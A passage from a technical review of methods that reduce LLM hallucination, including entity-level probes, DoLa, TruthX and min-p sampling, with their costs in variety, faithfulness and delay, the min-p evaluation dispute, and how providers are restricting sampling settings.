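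Token-Guard is the slowest of these systems. It took about 113 seconds and 12,100 tokens per question on four datasets, compared with 10 seconds and 780 tokens for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It may also need a reasonably capable model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, whose passages are long, while step-by-step reasoning scored 32.7.

### Flagging invented names as they appear

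In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark which names, dates and citations in a long answer need checking as the model writes them. The probe computes a risk for each token from the token's hidden state at a layer near the end of the model, and a name's risk is the highest among its tokens. Training rewards the probe for a high score on any one token of an invented detail, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

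The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each name or date and treated it as invented if it found no support or too little information. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 20 of 100 details were invented, Claude would flag about 16 of them and about 13 real ones. Almost half of the flags would be wrong, and the probe would learn partly from these mistakes.

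On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable matrices to the model's layers raised the AUROC to 0.90 but, unlike using the linear probe alone, changes the model. The linear probe also adds almost no computation. Obeso and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and repeated their main results on three other open models with 7 to 24 billion weights.

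Their probes trained on long text also worked on short trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers did considerably worse on long text. HalluCana's lookahead network was trained on short answers, which may be one reason it was so noisy. Training it on newer labels for long text might let the system veto fewer good candidates, though nobody appears to have tried this.

A probe of this kind detects an invented name only once the model has written at least part of it, so the benefit to the user depends on what the system does next. Obeso and colleagues mention stopping the answer as a proof of concept. Stopping at the first flag would suit short answers better than long ones, because longer answers give more chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 2% of correct details, an answer with 50 details, all correct, has a 64% chance of being cut off. Deleting only the flagged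 detail would lose less of the answer, and an additional search could find a correct replacement.

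## What is lost in fluency, variety and completeness

Deleting doubtful details or stopping an answer early removes errors, but it also gives the reader less information. Other methods make text duller, make the model decline to answer more often, or weaken an ability that nobody tested. These losses are separate, so a method can score better on one while getting worse on another.

| Cost | Usual measure | What can inflate the score |
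|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Ratings by people or a language model; counts of repeated phrases | Safe, generic sentences |
| Variety | Share of word sequences that are distinct, within one text or across several | Incoherent text, which seldom repeats itself |
| Completeness | True statements per question asked | Long answers that add false statements too |
| Willingness to answer | Share of questions answered | Guessing |
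| Other abilities | Tests of math, programming or use of a document | Testing only the ability that the method targets |

Figures for DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, show how these measures interact. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoLa on biographies written by two Llama 2 chat models. The last two columns are approximate because, like the earlier estimates for HalluCana, they are products of averages.

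| Model | Decoding | Requests answered | Facts per answer | Facts supported | Supported facts per request | Unsupported facts per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 77.0% | 37.6 | 52.5% | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | DoLa | 55.8% | 46.7 | 59.8% | 15.6 | 10.5 |

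With DoLa, a smaller percentage of the smaller model's facts were true, but readers got more true facts because the model wrote more. The larger model gave about as many true facts as before and a quarter fewer false ones, but it wrote no biography for 21 more of every 100 requests. Declining that many requests at random would have left only about 11 true facts per request, fewer than with DoLa. HalluCana also answered fewer requests, with its answer rate falling to 56%.

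### Why likely text repeats itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 repeated itself both when they searched for the most probable text and when they sampled from only the few most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting in 2019.

One explanation for repetition is that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears in the text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) describes this effect and also attributes repetition to the training data. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and a change in training that targeted these repetitions reduced the problem substantially.

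Greedy decoding can't escape such a loop, because it chooses the repeated token whenever that token is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 60%. Sampling usually escapes. Suppose each token of a 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of repeating the previous round. The chance of another exact copy is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and the chance of ten exact copies in a row is about 1 in 28,000.

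Chat models seem much less prone to this within a single answer. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) included greedy decoding in a test of creative writing by OpenChat 3.5, a small chat model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the greedy text won 46.6% of comparisons against text sampled at a temperature of 1, or 49.9% after adjusting for length. The margin of error was 3.7 points, so the two methods were close to tied.

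The loss shows up across answers instead. In the same paper, people read three stories by Llama 3 70B for each sampling setting and rated them from 1 to 10. One setting was top-p at 0.1, which is greedy whenever the top token has a probability of at least 10%. At a temperature of 1, stories from this setting scored 2.4 for variety, against 7.1 for unrestricted sampling. They also scored lower for quality (6.0 against 7.6), perhaps partly because the raters were reading nearly the same story three times. This sameness does no harm when a user asks a single factual question, but a request for ten story ideas may produce the same idea repeatedly.

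Both models date from 2024, so these results are only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### More truthful, but less faithful to the prompt

A method that helps a model recall facts may also make the model less likely to follow a document that contradicts them. Bi and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions that come with deliberately false statements. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The model is then asked for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, and the faithful answer is "German".

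The table compares ordinary decoding with DoLa, ICD (which contrasts the model with a copy trained to hallucinate) and two methods that edit hidden states, ITI and TruthX, all on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. The first column gives the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the right answer first. The other columns give the share of MQuAKE questions answered as the prompt required. The first two of these use ten worked examples, and the last uses MeLLo, a procedure that splits the question into parts and checks each one against the new statements.

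| Method | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE, direct answer | MQuAKE, step by step | MQuAKE, MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 37.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 54.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% | 60.5% | 29.8% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% | 65.7% | 31.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% | 26.5% | 22.6% |

Every method made the model less faithful. TruthX, which did best on TruthfulQA, did most damage. The 13-billion-weight model's accuracy on direct answers fell from 86.1% to between 67.1% and 74.2%, depending on the method. Reasoning step by step helped the unmodified 7-billion model slightly but hurt all four modified versions, possibly because each step is another chance to recall the real fact. (The TruthfulQA scores for DoLa and ICD may again be copied from the 2023 paper on ICD.)

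The modified models would not necessarily misread every document. The required answers are false, so a model that resists them is in one sense doing what a factuality method should make it do. Some replies also failed because of their format. Bi and colleagues count a reply as unfaithful if it doesn't follow the layout of the worked examples, and any method that disturbs the model's output could cause that.

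The results of their second experiment are harder to explain by format. On 2,000 questions, they compared the probability of tokens that belong only to the new statement with that of tokens that belong only to the memorized fact. All the methods made the new statement's tokens less likely and the memorized fact's tokens more likely, which is the wrong direction for a user asking about a changed company policy. Context-aware decoding shifts probability towards the document instead, so a system that handles both requests that depend on a document and requests that depend on memorized facts can't apply either approach to everything.

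### Does less hallucination mean less creativity?

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) compared DoLa with two remedies that don't change token selection. In one, Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. The other adds retrieved documents to the prompt. The comparison used Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for programming.

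One test, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems with about 30 human solutions each and up to five added constraints. To measure originality, a language model lists the techniques in each solution. With $T_i$ for the techniques in the model's solution to problem $i$, and $H_i$ for those in the human solutions, the score over $n$ problems is

$$\text{originality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|T_i \setminus H_i|}{|T_i|}$$

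A program that uses five techniques, one of which appears in no human solution, scores 0.2 even if it doesn't work. A separate score counts the programs that pass all the tests and obey the constraints.

The other test, CS4, consists of prompts for stories that must satisfy 7 to 39 constraints. It measures variety within each story, not between stories, by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. If these are 95%, 98% and 99%, the score is 0.92.

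The table gives the approximate change in originality or variety from ordinary generation. Retrieval was not part of the story test.

| Method | Programs (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen; −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for the two Llama models; +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral |
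| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear pattern | – |

These percentages are relative, so a 2.5% fall from an originality score of 0.200 leaves 0.195, a difference few users would notice. The scores for correctness and for meeting the constraints hardly changed. DoLa therefore reduces creativity only slightly, at least in these models, except for a large drop of 8% in the smallest one. Fixing errors doesn't have to reduce creativity, since Chain of Verification raised most of the scores, though it requires several rounds of writing. The main comparison doesn't measure how many hallucinations each method prevented, so it can't show how much creativity a user gives up per error avoided.

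Banerjee and colleagues suspected that DoLa subtracts layers that contribute to original output. They trained probes to predict which solutions would be original, and probes on the early layers did this best. Amplifying the five most predictive layers and suppressing the five least predictive ones raised originality in the Llama and Qwen models without reducing correctness. This fits their explanation, but the experiment doesn't reproduce what DoLa does, because DoLa changes only the final scores, not the layers themselves.

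### Min-p and the problem of fair comparison

Min-p sampling was proposed as a way to get variety without losing coherence, and the dispute over it is a good guide to testing such claims. The rule keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

$$p(x) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

This is the plausibility rule from contrastive decoding, used alone. Nguyen and colleagues usually set $p_{\text{base}}$ to 0.05 or 0.1. Their example is a sentence about rainbows that ends with "dispersion of". The probability that the next word is "light" falls from 98.3% at a temperature of 1 to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, top-p at 0.9 keeps many other words, so "light" comes up only 38% of the time. With $p_{\text{base}}$ at 0.1, the cutoff is 3.44%, which leaves only "light" (81%) and "sunlight" (19%).

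"Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs" reports that min-p sampling produced better and more varied text than top-p in models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, especially at high temperatures. The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
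| 2 | 0% | 6.2% |

Min-p and top-p are about equal at the lower temperatures that someone who wants right answers would use, though min-p looks much better at a temperature of 1.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the same model at a temperature of 2 scored 26% with min-p, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while its score with top-p fell to 6%.

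The main critique is *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer (2025) also gives a chronology of the dispute in a blog post with the same title. Their objections to the human ratings, which came from 54 people, are the most serious:

- The raters had also scored unrestricted sampling, but the original paper left those scores out.
- Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the settings into one statistical test. One of these settings was top-p at 0.1, whose near-identical stories pulled down the average for top-p.
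- For the high-variety settings, Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests of whether min-p beat another method. Two passed at the 1% level. None passed after a correction for the number of tests, which lowers the required level to about 0.08%.
- In written comments, more raters preferred unrestricted sampling than min-p.

They also reran GSM8K on 18 models, trying the same number of settings for every sampling method. The method made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three. When they repeated this with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

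Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They also ran a new human study with different software, because the original software applied temperature after removing tokens, and that order weakens the effect of any token-removal rule. The table gives the new ratings for quality and variety.

| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
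|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 / 6.2 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 7.2 / 6.5 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 6.0 / 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 5.8 / 5.9 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.3 / 1.3 |

Min-p clearly tolerates high temperatures better than top-p. But at a temperature of 2, the best settings of the two methods are almost tied at 7.4 / 7.0 and 7.5 / 7.1, with a typical error of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Only the 7.8 for variety stands out, and according to Schaeffer the published data give 5.8. Nguyen and colleagues have one better argument, a comparison of 20 settings for each method on GSM8K, in which min-p gave Mistral 7B a better combination of accuracy and variety than top-p did. That is the right kind of comparison, though it covers only one model and one task.

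Equal tuning matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high, partly due to chance. Suppose two methods are equally good and each measured score has a typical error of 1.9 points, about the error in the creative-writing test. If researchers try ten settings of one method and only one of the other, the best of the ten scores will beat the other method's single score by 2.9 points on average.

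Something like this may have happened in that test. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons and top-p's best won 51.3%, but a second run of that min-p setting with a different random seed won only 52.9%. After the adjustment for length, the second run scored slightly below top-p's best setting (53.8% against 54.7%).

Each method against hallucination can be adjusted to make fewer errors at some loss of variety or completeness, so testing it at a single setting gives only one point on a curve. A fair test plots the error rate against variety or the number of true facts per question, and tries the same number of settings for each method. It also includes greedy decoding and low temperatures, and checks the chosen settings on new questions. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) describes top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, so a comparison at one temperature can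 favor either. The automatic evaluation of REAL sampling came close to this kind of test, but its human ratings compared only one setting of each method.

### Delay

Running time depends on the length of the generated text as well as on any extra runs of the model. Nguyen and colleagues timed epsilon and eta sampling, two older rules for removing improbable tokens. With these rules, a test that took 5 minutes at a temperature of 0.7 took 30 minutes at 1.5, while top-p and min-p took 2 to 5 minutes at every temperature. The older rules ran on slower software, but much of the increase probably came from incoherent answers that continued to the length limit. A delay measured per token would not include this extra time, just as it did not reflect DESCAPE's longer answers.

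### What outside developers can control

Anyone who downloads an open model can read its hidden states and change its logits. Developers who use a closed model through a provider's interface normally can't see the hidden states and are also losing control of sampling.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens), and warns that some values cause an error. These models also reject requests that supply the start of the answer for the model to continue, so outside developers can't use methods that replace a doubtful fragment and resume from there. Developers can instead set the effort level, which controls how deeply the model reasons before it replies.

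Google is also phasing out sampling settings. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings and that future Gemini models will reject them. Ignoring a setting can mislead researchers more than rejecting it. Researchers who ran Gemini 3.6 Flash at five temperatures would find no real difference and could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on hallucination.

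OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that support for settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning is switched off.

Some interfaces show token probabilities. As of December 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page lists options to return the log probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 candidates per step. These values are enough to estimate entropy when a few tokens hold most of the probability, but not to run a probe on hidden states. Methods that need only text, such as asking twice and abstaining if the answers disagree, still work with any model.

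### Compared with training and search

Few experiments compare a sampling change with its main alternatives. In the work on factual-nucleus sampling, further training reduced the share of unsupported names about four times as much as the new sampling rule did, and the two reductions were additive.

When the model lacks a fact, retrieval can help more than modified sampling. Retrieving a document for every question raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12 to 14 points on SQuAD and HotpotQA, though it lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. Dynamic Focus Decoding raised the same model's scores by 3 to 4 points on TruthfulQA and StrategyQA. This is only a rough comparison because the tests differ.

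Anthropic has published experiments on two internal signals, P(IK) in 2022 and the refusal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, but neither paper describes a safeguard running in a product. Outside developers can't add such a safeguard to a closed model, so whether the model's users benefit from probes or altered sampling depends on the provider.
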